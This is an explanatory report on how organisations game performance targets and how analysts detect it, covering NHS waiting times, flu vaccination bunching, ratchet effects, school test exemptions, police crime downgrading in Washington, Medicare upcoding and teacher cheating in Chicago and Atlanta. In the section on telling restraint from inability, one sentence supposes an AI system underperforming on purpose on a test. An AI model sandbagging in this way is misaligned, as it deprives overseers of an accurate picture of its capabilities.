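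Staff could have changed the recorded times, so Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digit of each wait. In honest records, the ten digits should be about equally common. The actual digits suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of the records. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, which is odd if they could have avoided fines by altering a few more records.

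Gruber and colleagues also point out that hospital admissions, costs and deaths all jump at the four-hour mark, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Patients who would have stayed longest tend to be sicker. If someone altered only their recorded times, the group recorded as leaving within four hours would include more sick patients, and its admission rate would rise without any change in what doctors did.

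Suppose 800 patients would have left in the last hour before the limit, and doctors admit 30% of them to a ward. Another 200 would have left after the limit but are now recorded as leaving in that hour, and doctors would have admitted 50% of them. The combined group should have an admission rate of 34%, whether the 200 really left sooner or someone changed their recorded times. If the actual rate is 40%, altered times cannot explain the extra six percentage points.

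Gruber and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, and their main results are that admissions were still higher, and deaths lower, than the mix of patients would predict. They checked the adjustment on patients' ages, which a hospital cannot change, and found that the mix explained almost all of the jump in age. This supports the assumption that staff did not pick unusually healthy or sick patients to hurry through, although patients of the same age can still differ in ways that are not recorded.

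Faster treatment probably explains the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Deaths and waits both fell by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, while the effect on admissions was similar for both groups. When wards were crowded, the effect on admissions changed but the effect on deaths did not. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%, and many of them seem to have served only to end the measured wait, since the patients received little further treatment.

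The gain for near-misses came partly from longer waits for other patients. When many people in a department were approaching four hours, waits grew for new arrivals whom the researchers expected to stay three to four hours, but apparently not for those with simpler needs. The study estimates what would happen if the target disappeared but hospitals kept their existing staff and computer systems, so the 21 minutes exclude any general improvement that came from introducing the target.

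### Hospital trusts at the line

Bunching among whole organisations is harder to interpret than bunching among patients. Since 2012, the standard for English hospitals has been that at least 92% of the patients on their waiting list should have waited less than 18 weeks since referral. In *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023) used monthly figures from 128 to 139 trusts a year to test statistically whether the number of results jumps at the target.

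From 2015/16 to 2019/20, there was a large spike of trusts at 92%. In 2017/18 the government withdrew its fines for missing the standard, but the spike shrank only slightly. It disappeared in the pandemic year of 2020/21, when a typical trust had just 64% of its patients within the limit and hardly any could reach 92%. Quinn and colleagues suspect that managers wanted to avoid looking worse than other hospitals even after the fines ended, but their data could not show why the spike persisted.

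The standard's arithmetic helps explain which patients a trust might choose to treat. Suppose 1,000 patients are on the list and 90 have waited more than 18 weeks, so 91% are within the limit. If the trust treats 11 of those 90, the figure rises to 92%. If it instead treats 11 patients who have waited only a month, the figure falls to 90.9%, even if their need is more urgent. Once the trust reaches the 92% standard, it gets no further reward for treating a twelfth long-waiting patient.

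*Targets*, Edwards and Black's editorial on the study, warns that patients may wait much longer once they pass 18 weeks, because their waiting time no longer influences the reported figure. This is only partly right, because treating any of these patients still improves the figure. But the trust has no reason to start with those who have waited longest, since a wait of 50 weeks counts the same as a wait of 19.

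The incentive to neglect late patients is stronger when a target counts the people a hospital has treated, as the NHS cancer standards do. Suppose a hospital has treated 85 of 100 cancer patients on time this month and needs 85%. Treating one more patient, who is already late, would lower its result to 84.2%, which gives it a reason to postpone that treatment until next month. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* found a threshold effect at the standard of 62 days from referral to treatment in every year from 2010/11 to 2022/23. Postponed treatment could contribute to that pattern, but so could hospitals making an extra effort to treat patients in time.

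A spike at 92% can also form when trusts improve from below or slip back from above. Overall performance was declining before the pandemic, so some trusts may have been struggling to stay at 92%. An outsider could learn more by following each trust over time than by counting how many were at 92% in a given month.

### A spike that follows the target

Data from before the target existed make it much easier to show that the target caused the spike. Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues (2021), in *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems*, had such data for flu vaccination among NHS hospital staff. Until 2016, the government recommended vaccinating 70% of frontline staff but tied no national payment to this figure. From the 2016/17 season, trusts could lose part of their contracted income, typically £1 million to £2 million in all, if they fell short of a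 national target.

There was no spike at 70% in any of the four seasons before the payments. Afterwards, there was a spike in every season, and it moved with the target, which the government changed from 75% to 70%, back to 75% and then to 80%. A quirk in how hospitals count their staff might create a spike at a fixed percentage, but it would not follow the target.

The whole distribution rose as well. The median trust vaccinated between 46% and 58% of its staff in the four seasons before the payments, and between 71% and 80% in the next four. A test for bunching alone would have missed this large general rise. The payments probably produced both the rise and the bunching, though part of the rise could have come from more careful recording.

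In three of the four paid seasons, there was little or no statistical evidence of the spike by the end of December, but it was clear by the end of February, when the season closed. Trusts that were a little short of the target may have sent nurses round the wards to vaccinate more people, or they may have adjusted their reports. Vaccine stock records could help distinguish between the two. If a trust reported another 200 vaccinations in February but used no more doses, the reports are probably false.

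### Why a rising target weakens effort

Liaqat and colleagues think that earlier results probably influenced the government's choice of flu targets. Basing targets on past results causes the ratchet effect.

A simple bonus scheme shows how strong a manager's reason to hold back output can be. The manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target and loses *b* for each unit below it. Each year, the planner moves the target a share λ of the way from its old level to the latest output. If the target is 100, output is 110 and λ is 0.5, the next target is 105. The manager values a pound next year at δ pounds today, so if δ is 0.9, next year's pound is worth 90p now.

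The value of producing one extra unit this year, with output in later years unchanged, follows in four steps:

1. The manager earns *b* now.
2. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the manager *b*λ next year, or *b*δλ in today's money.
3. The effect on the target then fades, because each later revision removes a share λ of what is left. The target is λ(1−λ) higher after two years, λ(1−λ)² higher after three, and so on. In today's money, all these losses add up to *b*δλ/(1−δ+δλ).
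4. Subtracting the losses from the bonus leaves a real reward of *b*(1−δ)/(1−δ+δλ).

With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the real reward is 0.1/0.55, or about 18% of *b*, so an advertised bonus of £100 for an extra unit is worth about £18 to the manager. If the target never moved, λ would be zero and the bonus would be worth the full £100.

The manager's reward for a lasting improvement falls in the same proportion. A manager who finds a way to produce one more unit every year earns *b* in the first year, half of *b* in the second and a quarter in the third, as the target catches up. The total is worth about 1.8*b* today, compared with 10*b* under a fixed target. The planner still gets the extra unit every year, but the manager has much less reason to look for it.

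The formula assumes that the manager expects to stay indefinitely. A manager who will soon leave faces fewer raised targets, so the bonus is worth more to them.

| Years left under the scheme after this one | Real reward, as a share of *b* (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| No end in sight | 18% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 100% |

Caring less about the future has a similar effect. If δ falls to 0.5, the real reward for a manager who expects to stay indefinitely rises to 67% of *b*. The ratchet therefore weakens effort most among patient managers who expect to stay, and these may be the people an organisation most wants to keep.

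Evidence for the effect also comes from outside the Soviet Union. Bevan and Hood cite research by Goddard, Mannion and Smith that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. People can also resist a ratchet by negotiating an easy target from the start. The political scientist Oliver James claimed this had happened with several of the British government's spending targets after 1998. Bevan and Hood do not say how much either practice reduced performance, and most of their own evidence concerns other kinds of gaming.

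### Telling restraint from inability

A ratchet effect leaves no spike in the data. A factory that produces 105% of its plan may be holding back or doing its best, just as an AI system with a low test score may be underperforming on purpose or may lack the ability. To tell these apart, an outsider needs to see what happens when the reason for holding back disappears.

One way is for planners to promise half of their factories, chosen at random, that targets will not change for, say, five years, while revising the others' targets every year as before. Output should rise in the factories with fixed targets if managers have been holding back, but change little if they were already at their limit.

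The planners would have to keep their promise for this to work. If managers expect them to break it after a good year, output may stay low in both groups even though the factories could produce more.

As the calculation above shows, managers have much more reason to produce in their last year, so a sudden rise in output just before they leave suggests that they had capacity in reserve. But a departing manager can also raise output by skipping maintenance, which leaves the successor with worn-out machines. If output collapses and repair costs jump the following year, skipped maintenance probably explains the final rise.

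Past performance can provide a simpler check, as it does with the flu figures. In 2016/17, when the target was 75%, 21 trusts reported between 75% and 77%. The next year the target fell to 70%, and nine of those 21 reported between 70% and 72%. Inability doesn't explain the drop well, because those nine had apparently managed at least 75% the year before.

Staff at some of these trusts may have become less willing to have the vaccine, or the figures reported earlier may have been too high. If the trusts did stop early, fear of a tougher target was probably not the main reason. Further vaccinations earned no extra payment, and a single trust could do little to influence a national target.

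### Why curing one effect worsens the other

That lack of influence is the main advantage of a national target. Suppose the planner in the bonus example sets one target for 130 organisations and moves it towards their average output. An extra unit from one organisation raises the average by only 1/130 of a unit. The cost of a higher future target shrinks by the same factor, so the real reward rises from 18% to more than 99% of *b*.

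A single pass-or-fail target suits few of the organisations it covers. If three hospitals meet a waiting limit for 60%, 91% and 98% of their patients, a national target of 92% gives only the second a strong reason to improve. The first may give up, and the third could let its figure fall by six points and still pass.

The planner could instead ask each hospital to beat its own result from last year by one percentage point. The targets would be 61%, 92% and 99%, and all three hospitals would be close enough to their targets to have a reason to improve. But each would also know that a very good year would raise its target for the next. The first hospital might be able to reach 75% this year, but it would then need 76% to pass next year, so it would do better to stop at 61%.

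Quinn and colleagues suggest using several cut-offs with different rewards, so that more hospitals have one within reach. The flu scheme similarly made partial payments for lower vaccination rates, and Liaqat and colleagues found no bunching at those levels. However, 91% of trusts had already passed 60% in the scheme's two middle seasons, so most had no reason to stop there.

Bevan and Hood describe a trade-off in which basing future targets on past performance limits threshold effects but worsens ratchet effects, while setting one target for the whole system does the opposite.

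## Changing who is counted and how cases are classified

An organisation that falls short of a cut-off can also reach it by changing which cases are counted. Suppose 70 of the 100 pupils in a class would pass an exam, and the school excuses 10 of the 30 who would fail. The same 70 pupils pass, but now out of 90, so the pass rate rises from 70% to about 78% without any false marks or any extra learning. Excusing 23 would raise it to 91%.

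Those 10 pupils left the count altogether. Cases can also move to another category or another period, and a move between categories can make both categories look better. Suppose the three pupils in a school's upper set score 90, 80 and 70, and the three in its lower set score 60, 50 and 40. If the school moves the pupil who scored 70 into the lower set, the upper set's average rises from 80 to 85 and the lower set's from 50 to 55. The average of all six pupils is still 65.

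### Pupils who do not sit the test

American states in the 1990s often left some pupils in special education out of a school's rating, which gave schools a reason to place weak pupils in special education. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler (2002) used records of individual pupils in Florida and found that, after the state introduced a high-stakes test in 1996, schools became more likely to classify poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled, in categories that the ratings excluded. This happened mostly in low-income schools close to failing the state's standards.

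In Texas, a school's rating depended on the pass rates of separate groups, such as black, Hispanic and poor pupils. A school therefore gained most by exempting weak pupils in whichever group was holding its rating down. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback (2006) compared changes in exemptions between groups within the same school and found that schools exempted pupils strategically to a moderate extent.

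A school under pressure may also discover real disabilities it had overlooked, and some of the newly classified children probably needed the help. But better diagnosis should also add pupils to the disability categories that still count towards the rating, and should do so even in schools well above the rating threshold. Extra placements that appear only where they help the rating are much harder to explain as better diagnosis.

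An outsider who knows how many pupils missed the exam can at least put limits on the true pass rate. If 70 of the 90 pupils who sat the exam passed and 10 were absent, the rate for the whole class lies between 70%, if all the absent pupils would have failed, and 80%, if all would have passed. A rise in the reported rate from 70% to 78% could therefore occur without any improvement.

### Easy clients and well-timed exits

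A programme that chooses its own clients can raise its success rate by picking people who are likely to succeed anyway. For example, a job-training centre might have two kinds of applicant. Training raises the chance of finding work from 80% to 82% for the first kind and from 30% to 45% for the second. If the centre accepts only the first kind, it reports a success rate of 82% but helps just two more people find work for every 100 it trains, whereas accepting only the second kind would give it a success rate of 45% and help 15 more.

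A large US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act rewarded local centres partly for the share of trainees who found work, which gave them an incentive to choose people who were already likely to find it. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that the short-term results used to judge centres were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the programme's long-term effect on trainees. It also found that selecting easier clients did little to change the programme's overall benefit. Selection can therefore make a success rate almost useless as a measure of what training achieves, even when it does little harm to the training itself.

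Not everyone responded to the incentive. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996), an earlier study of one Texas centre by Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber, found that caseworkers tended to favour less employable applicants, apparently because they wanted to help the people who needed it most.

The centres could also influence when a result counted. The employment measure recorded whether trainees had a job on the day they officially left the programme, and centres had some freedom to choose that day. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 70%, its reporting year ends in June, and several trainees have finished their courses but not found work.

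- If 56 of the 80 trainees already recorded have jobs, the rate is exactly 70%. Recording one jobless trainee would lower it to 69.1%, so the centre waits until July.
- If 60 of the 80 have jobs, the rate is 75%. The centre can record five jobless trainees now, still pass with 70.6%, and keep those failures out of next year's figure.

Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that training centres timed their reports to increase their awards, and that this made the training less effective. If everyone who starts a course were counted at a fixed interval after starting, centres could not choose the reporting date or leave people unreported, but they could still choose easy applicants.

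### Which ambulance calls are life-threatening

The eight-minute target for English ambulance services covered only life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls), and the services themselves decided which calls qualified. Bevan and Hood report that Category A calls made up under 10% of emergency calls in some services and over 50% in others. Some regions have older or sicker populations, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

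A service could improve its figure by making the category narrower or wider, depending on which calls it moved. In an invented example, a service has 3,000 Category A calls and reaches 2,100 of them in time, or 70%. If it removes 250 remote-village calls that its crews would reach late, the rate becomes 2,100 out of 2,750, or 76%. If it instead adds 1,000 town-centre calls that are less serious and reaches 950 of them in time, the rate becomes 3,050 out of 4,000, which is also 76%.

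Narrowing the category is more dangerous, since the villagers may wait longer for an ambulance. Widening it may slow the response to the most serious calls if more calls compete for the same crews. The spread from 10% to 50% does not show how many services did either on purpose, because services that interpreted a vague definition differently in good faith would produce a similar spread. Their response times would be just as hard to compare.

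### Downgraded crimes in Washington

Police in Washington, D.C. publish a daily count of nine serious offences, including theft, burglary and assault with a dangerous weapon. Other offences, such as "taking property without right", are recorded in police files but left out of the count. Unlike theft, this lesser offence does not require an intention to deprive the owner of the property, so an officer dealing with a shoplifter has some discretion over which offence to record.

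Police managers used this difference long before the recent inquiries. According to depositions and court records cited by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news outlet, a senior officer in 2018 asked a captain to find a solution to the thefts that were driving up his district's figures. The solution was to record them as "taking property without right", and a former lieutenant acknowledged that this was done because the crime report left out that offence. This became standard procedure in the district, where another captain emailed officers in March 2019 asking them to reclassify minor thefts.

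The department's internal investigation, completed in 2026, produced larger numbers. According to the Washington Times (2026) account of the report, one captain downgraded 360 thefts to taking property without right. The captain admitted labelling crimes improperly and blamed extreme pressure from senior officers at crime briefings. A former district commander had reclassified 157 offences, but told investigators that the changes made the records more accurate. Another commander is accused of reclassifying 390 thefts, according to the Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring*. These totals may overlap, so adding them could count some cases twice.

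Claims about violent crime are more contested. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by the Republican majority's staff after interviews with eight current and former district commanders, accuses the then chief of promoting "intermediate" offences that the public count leaves out. One commander said that, after a shooting in which nobody was hit, they reported an assault with a dangerous weapon, but a superior passed down the decision to classify it as "endangerment with a firearm", which the daily count omits.

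The House Oversight Committee's Democrats drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) quotes a commander who thought that most endangerment cases would previously have been recorded as "unlawful discharge", a less serious offence. By that account, the new label made the recorded offences more serious. Others testified that false crime figures would hurt their own districts, because the department used the figures to decide where to send officers. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts, so readers had only the passages that each side chose.

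Federal prosecutors reviewed the police reports themselves, so their findings are more useful than the quotations either party selected. The US attorney said her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed over 50 witnesses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. She said a "significant number" of reports were misclassified in a way that made crime look lower, but gave no figure in that statement. A leaked draft cited by the House Oversight Committee Democrats found only six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way.

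The evidence is therefore strong for thefts and much weaker for gun assaults. Hundreds of relabelled thefts could noticeably change a single district's figures. Sixteen misclassified cases could not explain a large fall in violent crime, though the internal investigation concluded that one district often misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon.

NOTUS reports that the internal investigation did not find that the chief had personally told anyone to misclassify a crime, but did find that her treatment of senior officers had seriously harmed the department. Several officials said that she berated commanders at briefings. Such treatment can skew classification without an order to falsify anything, because a commander who expects to be humiliated over a rise in thefts has a reason to recheck every doubtful theft but no comparable reason to recheck the lesser offences.

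### Diagnoses that raise payments

*Upcoding* is recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, because a payment or a performance figure depends on them. The best-measured case is Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover older people. It pays more for people in worse health so that insurers have less reason to avoid them. The government calculates a *risk score* for each person from their recorded diagnoses, with 1.0 as the average. If the payment at a score of 1.0 is $12,000 a year, recording illnesses that raise the score to 1.1 brings the insurer another $1,200.

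Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, so they have little reason to record every condition. Comparing risk scores in traditional Medicare and private plans would not isolate the effect of this difference in incentives, because healthier people may choose one and sicker people the other. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at everyone on Medicare in a county. People who switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan do not change how healthy the county is. If the county's average risk score rises as more people switch, the likely reason is that private plans record more illness.

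Suppose private plans give the same person a score 10% higher than traditional Medicare would. In a county where the true average is 1.0 and 20% of people have private plans, the average recorded score is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.02. If the private share rises to 40%, the average becomes 1.04. Dividing the 0.02 increase in the average by the 0.20 increase in the private share gives the 10% difference, even if all the people who switched were unusually healthy. The method assumes that the county's real health was not changing at the same pace as enrolment.

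Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans raised risk scores by 6% to 16%. In March 2025, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that private plans' scores would be about 10% too high that year, even after the government's standard deduction for more intensive coding, and that this would cost about $40 billion. Medicare has since finished phasing in a new formula that no longer pays for some diagnoses, so the excess may have shrunk.

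A higher score can be accurate, since traditional Medicare's doctors leave real illnesses off the record, and a plan that finds untreated diabetes may do its patient a lot of good. The care that follows a diagnosis helps to distinguish such cases from false scores. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2024 that insurers received an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments and related chart reviews, with no other record of care. Either the patients did not have these illnesses or nobody treated them, and neither possibility suggests that the coding improved their care.

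### Where discretion ends

Some definitions can honestly be applied in more than one way. In 2025, Washington's crime figures showed 126 homicides and the Federal Bureau of Investigation's showed 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General regards both as correct under their own methods. For example, the city counts crimes by the date of the report, while the federal system uses the date of the offence. An assault with pepper spray may be a "simple assault" in the city's figures and an "aggravated assault" in the federal ones. A police force is using lawful discretion if it chooses the milder reading of an ambiguous rule, publishes that choice and applies it to every case every year. Its figures will be lower than another force's, but they can still show whether crime is rising.

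The problem begins when officials apply the milder reading only to cases that would hurt their figures. They may be able to defend each decision on its own, so the evidence has to come from all the decisions together. Suppose supervisors reclassify 100 crimes, moving 95 out of the published count and five into it. The imbalance looks suspicious, though honest corrections can also be uneven. Commanders in Washington testified, for example, that a video or a changed story can show that an offence was less serious than the victim first reported.

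A fairer comparison uses classification changes that do not affect the published count. If 60% of corrections between two unpublished offences are downgrades, but 95% of corrections between a published and an unpublished offence are, new evidence is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers could make the same comparison between years with and without heavy pressure. Upgrades also matter. Fox News' *Rank-and-file DC officers accuse superiors of downgrading crimes to mask real levels* relays a report that one Washington district had as many as 150 potentially misclassified incidents, but that supervisors later upgraded about half of them. Those upgrades are some evidence against a policy of only downgrading, although the other incidents kept the lower classification.

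In this report, selective use of a permitted reading counts as gaming, and an entry that no permitted reading supports is falsification. The captain who admitted labelling crimes improperly had, by his own account, falsified records. The commander who says he made 157 records more accurate may have falsified all, some or none of them, because the number of changes does not show whether they were correct. Recording an illness that a patient does not have is also falsification, even though the patient and the appointment are real, unlike those in an entry invented from nothing.

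### Recounting under a fixed definition

The best test for all these practices is to recalculate the figures with the definition and the population held constant. For a school, this means dividing the number of passes by the number of pupils on the roll at the start of the year. For a job-training centre, it means following everyone who began a course. Reclassified cases need more work, because someone has to decide again where each one belongs:

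1. Choose one written definition and apply it to every year.
2. Collect the cases in the published category and in any category to which officials could have moved them.
3. Draw a random sample from each category in each year.
4. Remove the original label, the date and the names of the officials, then mix the years together.
5. Have at least two reviewers with nothing to gain classify each case separately, and check how often they agree.
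6. Use the results to estimate the total for each year.

A hypothetical example shows how much reclassifying cases can change a trend. A police district reports that thefts fell by 20%, from 1,000 to 800, while its unpublished count of a lesser offence rose from 100 to 250.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as theft | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of these that reviewers call theft | 98% | 98% |
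| Recorded as the lesser offence | 100 | 250 |
| Share of these that reviewers call theft | 10% | 60% |
| Estimated thefts under one definition | 980 + 10 = 990 | 784 + 150 = 934 |
| Change | | −5.7% |

Thefts did fall, but only by about 6%. If the reviewers read 100 of the 250 lesser offences from the second year, chance could move the estimate of 150 by about 20 in either direction. The fall would then be between roughly 4% and 8%, still less than the reported 20%.

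Adding the two recorded categories together would have been an easier first check. The total fell only from 1,100 to 1,050, or 4.5%, which suggests that much of the reported improvement was relabelling. The blind review found that 140 of the 150 extra cases recorded as the lesser offence were thefts, and that genuine cases of that offence rose only from 90 to 100.

Both years in a comparison need the same scrutiny, because a steady error distorts a figure's level but not its trend. Los Angeles police acknowledged in 2015 that they had misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults between 2005 and 2012, which lowered the city's reported violent crime rate by 7%, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by the Washington Free Beacon. If the rate was 7% too low in every year, the percentage change from the first year to the last was still right. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed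 amid 'culture of coercive fear'* reports that in Washington, the prosecutors' draft found misclassification going back years before the last chief. Correcting only her years would make the fall in crime look smaller than it was.

The police computer system in Washington could help with such a recount. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, authorised users could change the classification of an approved report without telling the officer who wrote it, but the system logged who edited each report. No unit routinely examined those logs. Reviewers could use them to sample more heavily from reports that changed after approval. This method would miss cases such as the commander's shooting, where the decision came before anyone entered the report.

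Blind reviewers also depend on the written description of what happened. The inspectors examined 107 reports that supervisors had sent back for correction between 2021 and 2025, and 66 had a blank or inadequate narrative or lacked other required information. Rejected reports are presumably worse than most, but reviewers cannot correct a classification when the narrative is blank. An officer who wants to pass off a theft as a lesser offence can also leave out the detail that shows intent, and the reviewers will then agree with the false label.

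A review of police reports cannot find crimes that never got their own report. In August 2025, a Washington police supervisor directed that three calls go under a single case number, believing they concerned one event. A dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries. This seems to have been an honest mistake, but if it had not been caught, the public count would have shown one burglary, and a reviewer reading that report might have found it correctly classified.

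This is the inspectors' main reason for wanting the department to compare its reports with emergency calls. The department objects that call operators do not know the criminal code, so their descriptions will often differ from what an officer concludes after visiting the scene. That is a good reason not to treat every difference as an error, but a call log can still show that three people reported a burglary even if the operator classified it incorrectly.

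## False records: how they are made and detected

A blind recount can correct a wrong label on a real event, but it doesn't help when the reported event never happened. To detect a false record, an outsider needs either a separate record to compare it with or a pattern across many records that honest work would rarely produce.

### Two signals in Chicago classrooms

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt developed a way to find such patterns in school tests. They wanted to know how often teachers or administrators cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers after the test. They had Chicago pupils' answers to each question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, for grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000.

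The first signal is a jump in scores that vanishes the next year. Changing a pupil's answers doesn't teach the pupil anything, so the gain should disappear when the pupil takes the next test, unless next year's teacher cheats too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain from 0 (the smallest in its grade and subject) to 1 (the largest), ranked the same pupils' gains the following year, and combined the two:

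score signal = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71 out of a possible 2, while a class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.50 scores 1.15.

The second signal is an improbable set of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to estimate how likely the pupil was to choose each answer, then searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. It would not be suspicious for ten bright pupils to all get the first five easy questions right. But if each pupil in a weak class has a 30% chance of getting each of the last five questions right, the chance that one particular pupil gets all five is about 1 in 400, and the chance that two particular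 pupils both do is about 1 in 170,000.

This calculation treats pupils' answers as independent, which isn't quite true of pupils who share a teacher. Jacob and Levitt therefore used it only to compare classrooms with one another. They also added three other measures of suspicious answers:

- how closely pupils' answers agree across the whole test
- whether the agreement is concentrated in a few questions
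- whether pupils miss easy questions but get hard ones right

Neither signal is enough alone, because some honest classes will have strange answers or an unlucky second year. But in honest classes the two signals should be nearly independent. Suppose 5% of classrooms with ordinary answers show a jump followed by a loss. If no one cheated, about 50 of every 1,000 classrooms with very strange answers should show the same pattern. If 150 do, the estimate is that about 100 of them cheated, though the calculation can't identify which ones.

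In the Chicago data, the share of classrooms with a jump and a loss barely changed across the lower three-quarters of the range of suspicious answers, then rose steeply at the top. Jacob and Levitt estimated from this rise that 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on where they set the cut-offs. They summarise this as at least 4–5%, or about 200 classrooms a year according to the 2002 draft of *Rotten Apples*.

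The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers' method misses many cases. When they changed three consecutive answers on real answer sheets for a quarter of a class, it flagged the class only 4% of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it still missed more than 40% of cases.

They also left out the common practice of filling in pupils' blank answers. In many classrooms, almost every pupil's test ended in a long string of the same letter, which suggests that a teacher had done this. A teacher could reply that the class had been told to mark "C" for any unanswered question, which would be coaching rather than falsification. The answer sheets could look the same in both cases.

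### Why good teaching looks different

An outstanding teacher can raise test scores as much as a cheat can, but the pupils keep much of what they have learned. Their gains the next year may be a little below average, because an unusually good year often includes some luck. In the 2002 draft, classes with large gains kept most of them the following year if their answers had been ordinary, and lost most of them if their answers had been suspicious.

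Good teaching also leaves a different pattern of answers than tampering does. Pupils who are learning usually start to answer easier questions correctly before harder ones. Someone changing answers in a hurry is as likely to correct a hard question as an easy one, so the class may appear to solve difficult problems while failing simple ones.

Honest teaching might also produce unusually similar answers, for example on fraction questions in a class that spent months on fractions. Jacob and Levitt checked for this and found that the questions with the most similar answers were no more likely to test the same skill in suspected classrooms than in others. They also simulated a good teacher who helped half the class get six more questions right each, mostly easier ones, with some of the gain lasting into the next year. Their method wrongly flagged this teacher 2% of the time, but flagged a teacher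 who cheated crudely to produce the same gain more than half the time.

### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's public schools, read this research and invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for retesting. They had to choose by pupils' gains so far and their answers, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. Three to four weeks after the spring test, trained district staff gave pupils a different version of it and closely guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms.

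The table gives the reading results in points on the test's scale. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The random group combines reading and mathematics because each of its classes took only one test.

| Group | Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 39 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
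| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 20 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Anonymous tip-off | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The most suspect classes lost more than a year's worth of progress within a month, while the classes with large gains but ordinary answers lost nothing. Pupils knew the retest would not count, so some may not have tried hard, but the small loss in the random group suggests that this had little effect.

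The second row is the most worrying for anyone who reads only the reported scores. Those classes had seemed about average, but their pupils had made only about half a year's progress. Investigators who looked only for very large gains would have missed them.

The mathematics results were less clear. The main suspect classes lost 10.7 points of their 30.0-point gain, which still left them above the city average. One reason is that choosing classes with large gains also picks out some that really improved.

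The retest also showed that getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores. Identical blocks of answers were a fairly weak predictor, even though they look the most incriminating.

The district investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest falls. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that the district had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

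### How many accusations would be right

The probability that a flagged classroom actually cheated depends on how common cheating is, as well as on how good the test is. Suppose a system has 20,000 classrooms, and a test catches 80% of the cheating ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | If 5% cheat | If 0.5% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating classrooms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cheating classrooms flagged | 800 | 80 |
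| Honest classrooms flagged | 190 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 29% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. But when cheating is rare, there are so many honest classrooms that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces more false flags than there are cheating classrooms. A district that eliminates most cheating should therefore trust each new flag less than before.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the district retests the 279 flagged classrooms in the second column, and the retest also catches about 80% of cheating classrooms and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones. It would flag about 64 cheating classrooms and 2 honest ones, so 97% of the classrooms still accused would have cheated. Running another analysis on the same answer sheets would help less, because whatever made an honest class look suspicious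 the first time could do so again.

### Erasures and confessions in Atlanta

Jacob and Levitt had only the final answers, but investigators in Georgia could also use the answer sheets, on which a scanner can detect where someone erased a wrong answer and marked the right one.

Pupils also change wrong answers to right ones when they check their work, so the analysis compared each class with the state average. In an invented example, pupils across the state average two wrong-to-right erasures each, with a standard deviation of two. Individual differences largely cancel out in a class of 25, so class averages should have a standard deviation of only 2/√25 = 0.4. A class that averages more than 3.2 erasures is over three standard deviations above the state average. If class averages follow a bell curve, chance alone would put about one class in 740 that high.

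The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* reports that in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools (58%), more than a fifth of classes were over three standard deviations from the state norm on the 2009 state tests. The same was true of only 54 of about 1,800 schools (3%) in the rest of Georgia.

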